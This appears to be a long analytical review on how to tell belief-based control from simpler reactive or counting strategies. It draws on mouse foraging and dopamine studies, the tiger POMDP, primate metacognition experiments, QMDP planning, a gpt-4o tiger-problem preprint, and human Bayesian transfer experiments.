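Both mice and people waited longer when a failure was weaker evidence of a switch and when travel was slower. A barrier between the ports raised the number of failures that mice tolerated by 0.42, and slower travel in the game raised the number that people tolerated by 0.59.

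From the first session, the people ignored the number of rewards, while the mice took about six days to learn to do so. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the people knew from the game's instructions that an enemy was hiding at one of two edges of a wall. The mice had to discover this hidden structure themselves.

The researchers also silenced parts of the frontal cortex in mice by using light to activate inhibitory neurons. When they silenced the orbitofrontal cortex, the mice again tolerated more failures after more rewards (about 0.36 extra failures per reward), much as they had at the start of training. Silencing the nearby anterior cingulate cortex made the mice stay longer but did not make them sensitive to the number of rewards. Each experiment used six mice. The results suggest that the reset depends on the orbitofrontal cortex, but they do not show whether that region computes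 a probability or something simpler.

### A controller that counts failures

A much simpler controller gives the same main result without using p, q or any probability. It tracks only n, the number of failures since the last reward, and leaves when n reaches a threshold k.

This controller ignores the number of rewards, because n is 0 whether the mouse has just had one reward or ten. Its slope in the single-reward test is 0. It matches the inference-based model exactly for a mouse that has had a reward at its current port and leaves when the belief falls below a fixed level. Within one setting, R depends only on the number of failures since that reward and grows with each failure, so any cutoff on the belief is also a cutoff on n.

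Vertechi and colleagues describe the probability as in practice a function of the number of consecutive failures since the last reward. They found that this number was a far better predictor of when a mouse would leave than the time it had spent at the port. In *A reservoir of foraging decision variables in the mouse brain*, Cazettes, Mazzucato and colleagues used a version of the task for mice with their heads held still. They described the inference-based strategy as counting failures, restarting the count after each reward, and leaving when the count reaches a threshold. By that measure, 23 of 42 late training sessions looked inference-based and 19 looked stimulus-bound, so even trained mice did not always show the signature.

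Mice can count. In *Evidence for a Mixed Timing and Counting Strategy in Mice*, mice had to press one lever 10 or 20 times before switching to another, and all but one based the decision to switch at least partly on the number of presses.

Mice may also reset after a reward when the task gives them no reason to. Sutlief, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-reset interval timing drives patch foraging decisions through neural state transitions*, gave mice a port where the chance of water fell with the time since they arrived, regardless of the rewards they had received. The best policy was to leave at a fixed time after arrival, but well-trained mice relied mainly on the time since their last reward. A reset is therefore weak evidence that an animal has worked out what a reward means. In the two-port task, though, the mice learned to reset fully only with training, so the reset there was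 more than a fixed habit.

### Whether the adjustment excludes the counter

Mice changed their behaviour when p and q changed. This seems to be the strongest evidence against the counter, but it rules out only a counter with a fixed threshold. The mice had four days of training in each setting before the test sessions, which is plenty of time for a counter to learn by trial and error that a higher threshold brings more reward in the hard setting. They could have learned the effect of the barrier in the same way. Vertechi and colleagues consider a similar alternative, a value learner with one learning rate for rewards and another for failures. Training could raise the first rate until a single reward completely resets the learned value, and tune the second to each setting. They regard the result as analogous to inference. That is a fair description of the behaviour, but it leaves open whether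 the mouse represents p, q or the belief.

The human results are harder to explain by slow tuning, because each block of the game ended after 20 minutes or 280 points. At about 3 points per visit, reaching 280 points takes roughly 93 visits, which may still be enough to adjust a threshold. A later section covers another approach, fitting finite-state controllers directly to choices.

A transfer test would be a harder test for the counter. The three settings cover three of the four combinations of p and q, leaving out p = 0.3 with q = 0.9. Suppose a belief-based mouse leaves when the probability that the port is active falls below 10%. It will leave after one failure in the easy setting, two in the medium and four in the hard. In the missing setting, the probability is 7% after a single failure, so it should leave after one. A counter that has learned a threshold for each of the three settings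 has none for the fourth. If it adds the separate effects of changing p and q, it will wait for three failures. The mouse would need separate cues for p and q to recognise the new combination before it had time to learn from rewards there.

Behaviour just after a move could also distinguish a belief-based mouse from one that only counts failures. In the hard setting, a mouse that leaves after three failures has weaker evidence of a switch than one that leaves after six. If its first poke at the new port fails, its belief that the new port is active should be 0.82 in the first case and 0.98 in the second. A belief-based mouse may therefore go back sooner in the first case, whereas a mouse that restarts its count from 0 on arrival will behave the same way in both. The difference would show in visits without any reward, which Vertechi and colleagues excluded when they compared the settings.

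## Actions taken to gain information

In the foraging task, every poke could bring water and also gave the mouse evidence about the port, so a poke alone doesn't show which of the two the mouse wanted. Listening in the tiger problem is easier to interpret because its only use is to improve a later choice.

An information-gathering action produces an observation whose probability depends on the hidden state, so it can change the controller's belief about that state. When such an action has no other benefit, it looks like good evidence of belief-based control, because a controller that doesn't maintain a belief would seem to gain nothing from it.

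### What an observation is worth

*Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) defines the value of information in a POMDP as the expected increase in future reward from an information-gathering action over the alternatives. It helps to keep the cost of the action separate. Let Q(b, a) be the expected return from action a when the belief is b, and let bₒ be the belief after observation o. Then

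VOI(b) = Σₒ P(o|b) maxₐ Q(bₒ, a) − maxₐ Q(b, a)

The sum is the expected value of choosing with the observation, and the subtracted term is the value of choosing without it. The difference is never negative if the controller's model is correct, because the controller can ignore the observation. An observation is worth making when the difference exceeds the value lost by making it.

Suppose a controller in the tiger problem must open a door on its next move but can hear one sound first. At a belief of 0.5, opening a door without the sound gives an average reward of −45. With the sound, the controller is right 85% of the time and the average rises to −6.5, so the sound is worth 38.5.

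If the controller has already heard one sound from the left, its belief is 0.85. A second sound agrees with the first with probability 0.745, which makes opening worth 6.68. Otherwise the belief returns to 0.5 and opening is worth −45. The average is −6.5, the same as without the second sound. The second sound is worth nothing here because even a contradictory one leaves the two doors equally good, so it can never make the other door the better choice.

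In the full problem, the optimal controller listens again at a belief of 0.85 because it can keep listening if the next sound is contradictory. With a discount factor of 0.95 and optimal play afterwards, listening is worth 21.4 and opening a door is worth 11.9. The value of an observation therefore depends on what the controller can do next, and an observer who considers only the next choice can underestimate it.

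### How looking should vary

The formula predicts that a belief-based planner should look more when its belief leaves the best choice in doubt, or when a mistake would have worse consequences. It should look less when looking uses more time or other resources, and stop when no observation could change its choice.

In the tiger problem, the value of listening rises with the stakes. Hearing a first sound before a forced choice raises the chance of picking the right door by 0.35, so it raises the expected reward by 0.35 times the difference between the prize and the penalty. That increase is 38.5 when the penalty is −100 and 10.5 when it is −20. The table shows the returns for three rules in the full problem.

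| Penalty for the tiger's door | Open after one sound | Wait for a lead of two | Wait for a lead of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 43.3 | 31.8 | 17.8 |
| 100 | −73.6 | 19.4 | 16.3 |
| 150 | −146.7 | 11.6 | 15.3 |

As the penalty for opening the wrong door rises, the best rule changes from opening after one sound to waiting for a lead of two sounds at a penalty of about 29, and for a lead of three at about 123. Raising the penalty for listening also reduces listening, but when the wrong-door penalty is 100, the listening penalty would have to rise from 1 to about 21 before the controller should open after one sound. With a wrong-door penalty of 20, a controller with a lead of two should stop listening, because even a contradictory sound would leave it with a lead of one, and it would still open the same door.

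A fixed routine of listening until one side leads by two doesn't change with the penalty. It matches the optimal policy when the penalty is 100, but at 20 it keeps listening and earns 31.8 instead of 43.3. Changing the penalty can therefore separate a belief-based planner from the five-state counter, which the standard problem can't do. But, as in the foraging task, a counter could adjust its threshold by trial and error, so the test works only if the system knows about the new penalty before it can practise.

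### Declining a test and looking for food

In an opt-out task, an animal can attempt a problem for a large reward or decline it for a smaller, certain one. According to Watson (2024), in *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?*, the usual criterion is that the animal declines mainly on difficult trials and does worse when it cannot decline. Declining gains no information, but like looking for information, it should depend on how uncertain the animal is. Watson lists positive results in dolphins, rats, rhesus monkeys and honeybees, and failures in Arctic foxes and capuchin monkeys.

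*Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* summarises two experiments with rhesus monkeys. In Hampton's experiment, a monkey saw a picture and had to match it after a delay, but on some trials it could decline the test for a less preferred food. The monkeys declined at long delays. Kornell, Son and Terrace had monkeys bet on an answer they had already given. One icon gave a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong, while the other gave a small reward either way. The monkeys chose the risky icon more often after correct answers than after errors.

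Looking tasks are closer to the tiger problem. An experimenter hides food in one of several tubes, sometimes in view of the animal, and the animal can bend down and look into the tubes before choosing one. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, report that all the great apes look more often when they haven't seen where the food went. When looking takes more effort, apes make fewer unnecessary looks but still look when they need to, as the value of information predicts. Tomasello (2022), in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, concludes that apes monitor their uncertainty and sometimes gather more information before deciding.

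### The associative explanation

Animals might instead learn which stimuli to avoid. Suppose a monkey has to judge whether a pattern of dots is sparse or dense. A correct answer earns 1, an error earns 0, and declining always earns 0.7. If the monkey is right 95% of the time on very dense patterns and 55% of the time on intermediate ones, a learner that stores only the average reward for answering each pattern will attempt the very dense patterns and decline the intermediate ones. After training, this learner is a reactive policy, because it has a table of past rewards but no estimate of its own uncertainty.

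Smith, Beran and colleagues examined this explanation with formal models in 2008 and found good reason to take it seriously. Many experiments had rewarded the decline response directly, which encourages associative learning. Animals might also avoid difficult stimuli simply because those stimuli had led to errors.

In *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals* (2010), Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues tried to prevent humans and monkeys from using rewards and penalties to learn which trials to decline. Subjects completed a whole block of trials before receiving any feedback. The feedback was then summarised in a rearranged order, so no reward or penalty directly followed the trial that had earned it. Both species still declined the most difficult trials.

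Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, argued that simple reinforcement learning explains this result. Delayed feedback makes such learning harder but doesn't rule it out. A learner that spreads credit over all its choices in a block could still find that blocks in which it declined more of the hard trials tend to end with fewer penalties.

Other controls test whether declining carries over to new tasks and stimuli, or have the animal bet before or after the test instead of during it. Separating the bet from the test addresses another possible explanation, response competition, in which an animal looks or declines only because nothing draws it strongly towards an answer. Subias and colleagues report a consensus that simple associative learning can't fully explain the primate results. *Knowing Ourselves Together* is more sceptical, and describes the results as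 consistent with the view that model-free reinforcement learning, which learns the value of actions without a model of the task, is enough. It cites evidence that inactivating prefrontal cortex in rodents and monkeys can change how well they judge their own performance without changing the performance itself. This suggests a separate computation for self-judgement, though model-free learning might also produce it.

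The betting task is stronger evidence against a simple table of rewards than Hampton's task is. In Hampton's task, a monkey could have learned to associate an external cue, the length of the delay, with failure. In the betting task, the bets followed the monkeys' own successes and errors, though a monkey could still have learned that some pictures are easier to remember.

Part of the dispute is about whether an animal knows that it is uncertain, which is more than belief-based control requires. According to Subias and colleagues, Carruthers and Williams hold that ignorance can make an animal curious, and that curiosity can drive a search, without the animal representing its own ignorance. This view is compatible with belief-based control. A controller in the tiger problem listens because its belief is 0.5, and it needs no second belief about how uncertain the first one is. The associative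 explanation is a greater challenge to belief-based control because it involves neither belief.

In Watson's simulations, animals could evolve a fixed bias towards or against attempting a task. They could also evolve an ability to judge their chance of success on each occasion, but this ability carried a fitness penalty. When difficulty varied little, the bias was enough to decide whether to attempt a task, and the ability stayed low. When tasks were mostly easy and well rewarded, animals earned about the same whatever their level of this ability. An opt-out experiment therefore needs to mix easy and difficult trials, and total reward may not show which animals judge their chances.

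### Cost and stakes in wild macaques

In *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques*, Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024) presented ten free-ranging monkeys with food in one of four tubes, and varied the effort needed to look inside and the stakes. In obvious trials, the experimenter put her finger into only the tube with the food. In ambiguous trials, she passed the food from hand to hand and put her fingers into all four. Raising the tubes made it easier to look inside. The high-stakes food was a peanut, which the monkeys preferred, and the low-stakes food was a piece of sweet potato or carrot.

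In ambiguous trials, the monkeys found the food 82% of the time after looking and 25% of the time without looking, the rate expected by chance. In obvious trials, they found it 100% of the time after looking and 99% of the time without. Looking therefore raised their success rate by about 57 percentage points in ambiguous trials and 1 point in obvious ones.

The table shows the percentage of trials in which each monkey looked. The columns marked "peanut" show high-stakes trials, and the others show low-stakes trials.

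| Monkey | Obvious, low cost | Obvious, high cost | Obvious, high cost, peanut | Ambiguous, low cost | Ambiguous, high cost | Ambiguous, high cost, peanut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaara | 57 | 32 | 41 | 85 | 81 | 43 |
| Gattsu | 57 | 34 | 49 | 76 | 36 | 41 |
| Izuna | 62 | 20 | 10 | 100 | 80 | 90 |
| Kikuhime | 60 | 20 | 25 | 95 | 82 | 47 |
| Manta | 44 | 12 | 18 | 88 | 82 | 82 |
| Paku | 17 | 14 | 8 | 100 | 88 | 86 |
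| Puriko09 | 48 | 24 | 52 | 88 | 35 | 67 |
| Spot | 52 | 24 | 42 | 95 | 74 | 63 |
| Tim | 63 | 26 | 52 | 92 | 77 | 83 |
| Yubisashi | 100 | 86 | 69 | 100 | 92 | 92 |

Nine of the ten monkeys looked significantly more often in ambiguous trials than in obvious ones in at least one condition. The exception, Yubisashi, looked almost every time.

The monkeys looked less often in both kinds of trial when looking took more effort, but this is weak evidence because Subias and colleagues had chosen the two heights in each session by how often the monkey looked at them. Comparing unnecessary looks with necessary ones is more informative. Gaara, Izuna, Kikuhime, Manta and Tim cut back on looking in obvious trials but still looked in at least 77% of ambiguous trials. The drop in obvious trials was statistically significant for Izuna, Kikuhime and Tim.

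The behaviour of Gattsu and Puriko09 is harder to explain by the value of information. When looking became more demanding, both looked much less often in ambiguous trials, where they needed to look. If looking had become too demanding to be worthwhile even in those trials, they should have stopped looking in obvious ones, but Gattsu still looked in 34% of obvious trials and Puriko09 in 24%.

The stakes had no significant effect on the group. At high cost, Gattsu, Puriko09, Spot and Tim looked more often in obvious trials when the food was a peanut, but not significantly. In ambiguous trials, Puriko09 looked significantly more often for a peanut, while Gaara and Kikuhime looked significantly less. Only Tim responded to both cost and stakes as apes do. Eight of the sixty individual comparisons of cost and stakes were significant, when about three would be expected by chance.

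The monkeys also looked in 44% of obvious trials, when looking was unlikely to change their choice. Their first look went to the tube with the food about 95% of the time, so they evidently remembered where it was. They may have been checking that the food was still there, or they may simply have liked looking at it. In ambiguous trials, the most common excessive search was looking into the fourth tube after finding the other three empty. An animal that simply looked into tubes until it saw food, and then chose that tube, would make the same mistake.

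The results are good evidence that the monkeys' looking depended on what they had just seen, but much weaker evidence that the monkeys weighed the value of looking against its drawbacks.

### Looking without a belief

A reflex can produce more looking when a stimulus is ambiguous. A robot that scans an object again whenever the contrast of its image is below a fixed level will look more at unclear objects, even though it has no memory or beliefs. Similarly, a monkey in the tube task could learn to look whenever fingers go into all four tubes. Subias and colleagues acknowledge that the hand movements and the time taken to hide the food differed between the two kinds of trial. Seven of the ten monkeys had also seen a few ambiguous trials in an earlier study, so they had some opportunity to learn the cue.

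A matched-history test can expose a robot that scans ambiguous objects by reflex. The experimenter presents the same ambiguous stimulus twice, once after conclusive evidence about the hidden state and once without it. A belief-based planner has no reason to scan the object once it has seen the conclusive evidence, but the reflexive robot scans it both times.

### A belief without the value of information

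The opposite failure is also possible, because a controller can compute an exact belief and still place no value on information. The standard example is QMDP, an approximate planning rule from 1995. As *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) explains, it assumes that all uncertainty about the state disappears after one step. QMDP first calculates Q_MDP(s, a), the return from action a in state s for a controller that can always see the state. It then chooses the action with the highest average under its belief:

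Σₛ b(s) Q_MDP(s, a)

QMDP calculates the value of each action as if the state will be known at the next step whatever is done now, so it adds no value for actions that reveal the state. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) concludes that planners of this kind don't take informative actions. Hauskrecht, more carefully, notes that QMDP never selects investigative actions in some problems but may select them in others, even where a controller that could see the state never would.

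In the tiger problem, a controller that can see the tiger has a return of 200, so QMDP values each action at its immediate reward plus 0.95 × 200 = 190. Listening is worth 189. If b is the probability that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door is worth 90 + 110b, which exceeds the value of listening only when b is above 0.9. QMDP therefore listens when b is 0.5 or 0.85 and opens the door when b is 0.97, as the optimal policy does. If the penalty for opening the tiger's door falls from 100 to 20, QMDP's threshold for opening a door falls to about 0.63 and it opens one after a single sound, as the optimal policy also does.

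QMDP thus passes the test of changing stakes, but it listens only because doing so avoids a risky door for one step at a small penalty. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) describes any reduction in uncertainty under QMDP as incidental, and it is clearly incidental here.

The difference appears if the controller can also wait, which gives zero reward and produces no sound. QMDP assigns a value of 190 to waiting and 189 to listening, so at a belief of 0.5 it waits forever and its return is 0. The optimal policy never waits, and its return is still 19.4. An observer might conclude from the waiting that QMDP has no belief, although it computes the correct one at every step.

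### Language models and the tiger problem

The preprint *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) tested three agents on the tiger problem. All three used gpt-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024, so the results may not apply to newer models. The reactive agent saw only the latest observation. The verbal-belief agent kept a written summary of its belief and revised it at each step. For the third agent, a separate program calculated the exact belief and gave it to the model without the history. Each agent played the same 40 episodes, with one sound available before its first action.

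| Agent | Correct door | Listens per episode | Mean discounted return (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 32 of 40 | 0 | −12.00 (−25.75 to 1.75) |
| Verbal belief | 32 of 40 | 0 | −12.00 (−25.75 to 1.75) |
| Computed belief | 38 of 40 | 1.45 | 3.06 (−4.41 to 8.24) |

The reactive and verbal-belief agents opened a door on their first turn in every episode, so keeping a written belief made no difference to their scores. But the verbal-belief agent may not have had a useful belief. Its recorded belief averaged 50–50, but the scoring method counted any summary without usable numbers as 50–50.

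The advantage of the computed belief is uncertain. Chattopadhayay and Halder write that only this agent's interval excludes zero, but the interval in their table includes zero. In a separate run of 25 episodes with the same prompt and settings, the agent chose the correct door 21 times and its mean return was −9.23.

The agent's listening also does not show that it valued information. Chattopadhayay and Halder describe a prompt that tells the model to maximise its expected immediate reward. In the tiger problem, an agent that follows this instruction will listen until its belief passes 0.9, for the same reason as QMDP.

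In another variant, the program never used the sounds to update the belief, so the belief stayed at 50–50. This agent listened 19 times per episode on average, and 23 of its 25 episodes ran out of time before it opened a door. It listened far more than any other agent, but the sounds had no effect on what it did. To show that a system gathers information, an observer needs to check that the results affect its later choices, as they did for the macaques.

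Chattopadhayay and Halder also planned a version of the equal-belief test with 200 pairs of different histories that lead to the same belief. To save money, they instead searched for such pairs in episodes they had already run, and found none in the tiger problem. The reactive and verbal-belief agents could not have produced any, because they always acted after a single sound. An experimenter could construct a pair directly, since "left" and "left, right, left" both give a belief of 0.85.

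The search did find 24 pairs in a second task, a simulated attack on a computer network. The verbal-belief agent's choices differed slightly between paired histories, with a median divergence of 0.043 on a scale where 0 means identical choices. The median was 0 for both the computed-belief agent and the reactive agent. The reactive agent's score is not evidence of a belief, because an agent that ignores the past treats any two histories alike if they end in the same observation.

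## Graded responses to ambiguous cues

Every sound in the tiger problem is equally reliable, but most real cues vary in strength. A response is graded if its size or probability changes smoothly with the strength of the evidence. For example, a driver might slow down a little for a faint shape in the fog and a lot for a clear one. Graded responses are weak evidence that an agent is acting on a probability, because a reactive policy with a noisy sensor or some randomness in its choices can produce the same pattern.

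### A cue with noise

Suppose the hidden state is either "plus" or "minus", and a controller earns 1 for naming it correctly and 0 otherwise. It receives a cue x, which follows a normal distribution with mean +1 in the plus state and −1 in the minus state. The standard deviation, σ, is the same in both. The density of x around a mean μ is proportional to exp(−(x − μ)²/2σ²), so the log of the ratio of the two densities is [(x + 1)² − (x − 1)²]/2σ², or 2x/σ². Bayes' rule adds the prior:

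log [P(plus | x) / P(minus | x)] = 2x/σ² + log [P(plus) / P(minus)]

If the prior odds are 3 to 1 in favour of plus, the last term is log 3, about 1.10. A belief-based controller should then answer "plus" whenever x is above −0.55σ². This switching point is −0.55 when σ = 1 and −2.20 when σ = 2, because a noisier cue has to point more strongly towards minus to outweigh the prior.

With σ fixed at 1, a reactive policy that answers "plus" whenever x is above −0.55 gives the same answer as the belief-based controller for every x. Both controllers switch abruptly at −0.55, but an experimenter would see the proportion of "plus" answers rise smoothly with the stimulus, because the experimenter controls the stimulus and not the reading inside the controller. If the sensor adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, both controllers answer "plus" 33% of the time for a stimulus of −1, 71% for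 a stimulus of 0 and 94% for a stimulus of +1.

Random choice can also smooth the curve. A controller that answers "plus" with probability equal to its belief will do so 75% of the time when x = 0, and more often as x rises. A stochastic reactive policy can have the same probabilities built in, so the curve can't be used to tell the two apart. The same problem arises in interpreting the behaviour of animals that decline difficult trials more often than easy ones.

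These policies match because the task needs no memory once the prior and σ are fixed. The question is therefore whether the controller combines a prior with the cue's reliability or has only learned a response to each cue.

### What moves the switching point

When σ changes from 1 to 2, the belief-based controller moves its switching point to −2.20 and is right 78% of the time, while the fixed rule stays at −0.55 and is right 73% of the time. That is worse than always answering "plus" (75%). As with the changed penalty in the tiger problem, the difference is informative only before the controller can adjust by trial and error. The controller must also be able to tell that σ has changed, for example because the image is blurred.

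Payoffs also move the switching point. *Decision-theoretic models of visual perception and action* (Maloney and Zhang, 2010) describes how the best rule depends on the probability of each cue in each state, the prior, and the gain from each action. If a correct "minus" is worth twice as much as a correct "plus", the switching point in this example rises from −0.55 to −0.20 for σ = 1, and from −2.20 to −0.81 for σ = 2.

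However, prior odds of 1.5 to 1 with equal payoffs give the same switching points, so an observer can't work out both the prior and the payoffs from those points. *The Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perceptual Decision* raises the general question of how much of a Bayesian model researchers can recover from behaviour.

### Bayesian transfer

Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, argue that near-ideal performance is necessary for a Bayesian account of perception but is only weak evidence for it. They show that a process with little resemblance to Bayesian decision theory can combine perceptual cues almost optimally. Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, describe the alternative to Bayesian computation as a look-up table, which a learner builds by finding the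 best response to each combination of prior and cue separately.

Maloney and Mamassian propose a stronger test, which researchers now call Bayesian transfer. The experimenter trains a subject on some combinations of prior, reliability and payoff, then presents a new combination before the subject can learn a new rule from feedback. A subject who has learned the components separately can combine them immediately, but one who relies on a look-up table has no entry for the new combination.

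In the example above, an experimenter could train a subject on prior odds of 3 to 1 with σ = 1, and on even odds with both σ = 1 and σ = 2. The best switching points are −0.55, 0 and 0, respectively. The new combination is 3 to 1 with σ = 2, where a belief-based controller should switch at −2.20. A learner that adds the separate effects of the prior odds and σ will wrongly stay at −0.55, as it would also fail in the untrained setting of the foraging task.

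### Finding a hidden octopus

Researchers have mostly tested transfer with tasks in which people estimate a position. Suppose a target's position follows a normal distribution with variance σₚ², which is the prior. A person sees n dots scattered around the target with variance σ_d². The best estimate is a weighted average of the centre of the dots and the centre of the prior, and the weight on the dots is

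w = σₚ² / (σₚ² + σ_d²/n)

Researchers measure the weight a person gives to the dots as the slope of a line relating the person's answers to the centre of the dots. The weight is 1 if the person relies only on the dots and 0 if they ignore them.

Kiryakova and colleagues asked people to locate an octopus using eight dots, described as its tentacles. A white octopus and a black one lived in different parts of the screen, and one moved around more. The dots had a standard deviation of 0.6%, 3% or 6% of the screen's width. For the octopus that moved around more (a standard deviation of 2.5%), the ideal weight on the dots falls from 0.99 to 0.85 and then 0.58 as the dots spread out.

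In the first experiment, 26 people did 1,500 trials in five blocks, and the widest dots appeared only in the last two blocks. People gave less weight to the medium dots than to the tight ones, and less weight to the dots when the octopus tended to stay in one place. They also gave less weight to the new, widest dots than to the medium ones, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.103).

In the second experiment, the researchers told 12 new people that one octopus tended to stay in a particular area and the other moved quite a bit. These people did give less weight to the widest dots than to the medium ones (p = 0.034). A direct comparison of the two experiments suggests that the instructions changed how much people adjusted their weights to the spread of the dots (p = 0.011). The effect was modest (partial eta squared = 0.118), accounting for about 12% of the variation not explained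 by the other effects.

This is limited evidence of transfer, because people saw the octopus's true position after every trial, including trials with the new dots. Their weights did not change significantly between the last two blocks, but each block had 100 trials with the widest dots, so people could have learned a new response early in the first of these blocks. Kiryakova and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out.

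They also describe an earlier experiment that withheld feedback. People first learned one prior with two kinds of cue, then a new prior with only one of them. When the other cue returned, people immediately gave it a different weight from before. This is better evidence against a look-up table, but a person who had learned to trust one cue less under the new prior could have trusted both less.

Everyone in the octopus experiments relied too heavily on the medium and wide dots. A third experiment, in which 12 people saw all three spreads from the start, gave a similar result, so the excess was not only a failure to transfer learning to new spreads. In the best-fitting model, people consider how accurately they can find the centre of the dots, but forget that the centre may itself be some distance from the octopus. People who make this mistake may still be computing beliefs, but from a wrong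 model of the cue.

### Measuring partial transfer

People who rely too heavily on the dots have little room to show transfer, because their weights start near 1 and should change less than the ideal weights do. Lin, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Are we really Bayesian?*, dealt with this by comparing each person's change in weight with the change that the person's own earlier behaviour predicted:

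transfer score = (weight on new trials − learned weight) / (predicted weight − learned weight)

A score of 1 means full transfer, and 0 means none. To predict the new weight, the researchers measured how accurately each person could find the centre of the dots. Suppose a person's errors have a variance of 1 and the person gives the dots a weight of 0.8. The formula for w then implies a prior variance of 4. If the person's errors for a new kind of dots have a variance of 4, the predicted weight is 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5. A person who uses a weight of 0.65 has made half the predicted change and scores 0.5.

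Lin and colleagues asked people to use five splashes to locate a coin in a pond. During the transfer phase, participants saw their scores but not the coin's position, and their performance on the new trials did not improve with practice. The researchers ran both experiments twice, with different people each time.

In the first experiment, people learned two priors, each paired with a different spread of splashes, and then saw one of the priors with the other's spread. One group learned the priors one after the other, and another group learned them together. The second experiment used only one prior. One group trained on narrow and wide splashes and first saw medium ones in the test. The other group trained on narrow and medium splashes and first saw wide ones in the test.

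| New condition | Transfer score, first dataset | Transfer score, second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| New pairing, priors learned one after the other | 0.59 (48 people) | 0.52 (80 people) |
| New pairing, priors learned together | 0.46 (48 people) | 0.50 (79 people) |
| New spread between the trained ones | 0.85 (35 people) | 0.84 (82 people) |
| New spread wider than the trained ones | 0.35 (40 people) | 0.40 (82 people) |

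The scores for new pairings in the first dataset are means, and the rest are medians. Scores for new pairings were significantly above 0 and below 1, and learning the priors together made no significant difference. In the second experiment, people transferred better to a spread between the trained ones than to a wider one, but the difference was significant only in the second dataset (p = 0.02, compared with p = 0.08 in the first). The abstract describes transfer as suboptimal in both groups, but transfer to the in-between spread did not differ significantly from full transfer.

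The scores should be treated with some caution because they become unstable when weights are near 1. In the second experiment, people gave the medium splashes a typical weight of 0.98, which implies that the prior variance is 49 times the variance of the person's errors. A weight of 0.99 implies 99 times, so an error of 0.01 in measuring the weight can roughly double the estimated prior variance. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this problem and excluded extreme scores to reduce it.

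In the second dataset, people gave the widest splashes more weight than the ideal of about 0.62. The median weight was 0.93 among people who had not trained on these splashes and 0.87 among those who had trained on them with feedback, so the lack of training explains only a small part of the gap.

### What partial transfer implies

The results count against both a look-up table that treats every combination separately, which would give a transfer score of 0, and exact Bayesian computation, which would give a score of 1 even for spreads wider than those in training. Scores varied widely, so an average of 0.5 could come from a mixture of people who transferred fully and people who didn't transfer at all, rather than from everyone transferring partially.

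We would also expect partial transfer from a learner that fits a smooth rule to its training examples. Such a learner could map the position and spread of the dots to an estimate without representing the prior and the reliability of the dots separately. It would do well on spreads within the trained range and worse on spreads outside it.

Lin and colleagues compared a Bayesian model with two simple alternatives, a linear rule relating weights to reliability and a model that used remembered coin positions. The Bayesian model fitted better than either, and the linear rule predicted no transfer to the widest splashes. They suggest that people learn an approximation to Bayesian inference that works well near their past experience. This seems the most reasonable reading, but such an approximation might just be a flexible smooth rule. New conditions outside the training range are therefore a better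 test than conditions inside it, because fewer reactive policies can mimic belief-based control there.

None of these experiments requires memory within a trial. The octopus's colour identifies the prior, and the dots stay on the screen until the person answers. After training, a reactive policy could give the ideal answer every time, so transfer is evidence about how a system arrives at its responses, not about whether it tracks a hidden state over time.

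### Mice with in-between rewards

Babayan, Uchida and Gershman (2018), in *Belief state representation in the dopamine system*, used a task in which the hidden state lasted for several trials. They gave 11 mice sugar water in blocks of five trials. Every trial in a block gave the same amount, either 1 or 10 microlitres (µL), and the same smell came before both amounts, so a mouse had to use the first reward in a block to predict the rest. After more than 20 days of training, they occasionally gave blocks of 2, 4, 6 or 8 µL instead, which made the type of block ambiguous.

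The study compared two explanations of what a mouse expects. In the standard learning model, all blocks count as one state with a single expected reward, so the prediction error (reward received minus reward expected) rises linearly with reward size. In the belief model, the mouse uses the first reward to compute the probability that the block is "small" or "big", and expects an average of the two usual rewards weighted by those probabilities.

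The table works this out for the second trial of a block. It assumes that the two kinds of block are equally likely and that the mouse perceives rewards with a standard deviation of 2 µL. For simplicity, the single-state column leaves out what the mouse learns from the first trial. Including this learning would make the line less steep, but still straight. The last column is for a simpler controller that doesn't use probabilities. It predicts 1 µL if the first reward was below 5.5 µL, and 10 µL otherwise.

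| Reward (µL) | Belief that the block is "big" | Prediction error, single state | Prediction error, belief model | Prediction error, two-way switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.01 | −4.5 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 2 | below 0.01 | −3.5 | +1.0 | +1 |
| 4 | 0.03 | −1.5 | +2.7 | +3 |
| 6 | 0.75 | +0.5 | −1.8 | −4 |
| 8 | above 0.99 | +2.5 | −2.0 | −2 |
| 10 | above 0.99 | +4.5 | 0.0 | 0 |

In the belief model, the prediction error rises, falls and rises again as the reward increases, even though the belief changes smoothly in one direction. The error falls in the middle of the range because the expected reward rises faster than the actual reward there. A reward of 4 µL is better than expected because the mouse believes it is in a small block, while 6 µL is worse than expected because the mouse probably expects 10 µL.

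#### Dopamine recordings

Many neuroscientists think dopamine neurons signal prediction errors. Babayan and colleagues recorded these neurons with a fluorescent protein that brightens when the cells are active. On the first trial of a block, the response rose steadily with the size of the reward, so the neurons could distinguish the new reward amounts. On the second trial, the response rose and fell as the reward increased. Of the six models the researchers compared, only those that used beliefs reproduced this pattern.

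One sentence in the results describes larger responses to 6 and 8 µL than to 2 and 4 µL, the opposite of the belief model's prediction. This is probably a slip, since the rest of the paper presents the responses as matching the model.

#### Licking

The behavioural evidence is weaker. Mice lick before a reward arrives, and they lick more when they expect a larger one. Between the first and second trials, licking changed roughly in proportion to reward size. Between the second and third, it rose after the smaller intermediate rewards, fell after the larger ones, and did not change after 1 or 10 µL. This matches the belief model's prediction errors. A cubic curve fitted the changes best, but the fit alone is not strong evidence because a cubic has four coefficients and there were only six reward sizes. On later trials, the average changes in licking showed no such pattern.

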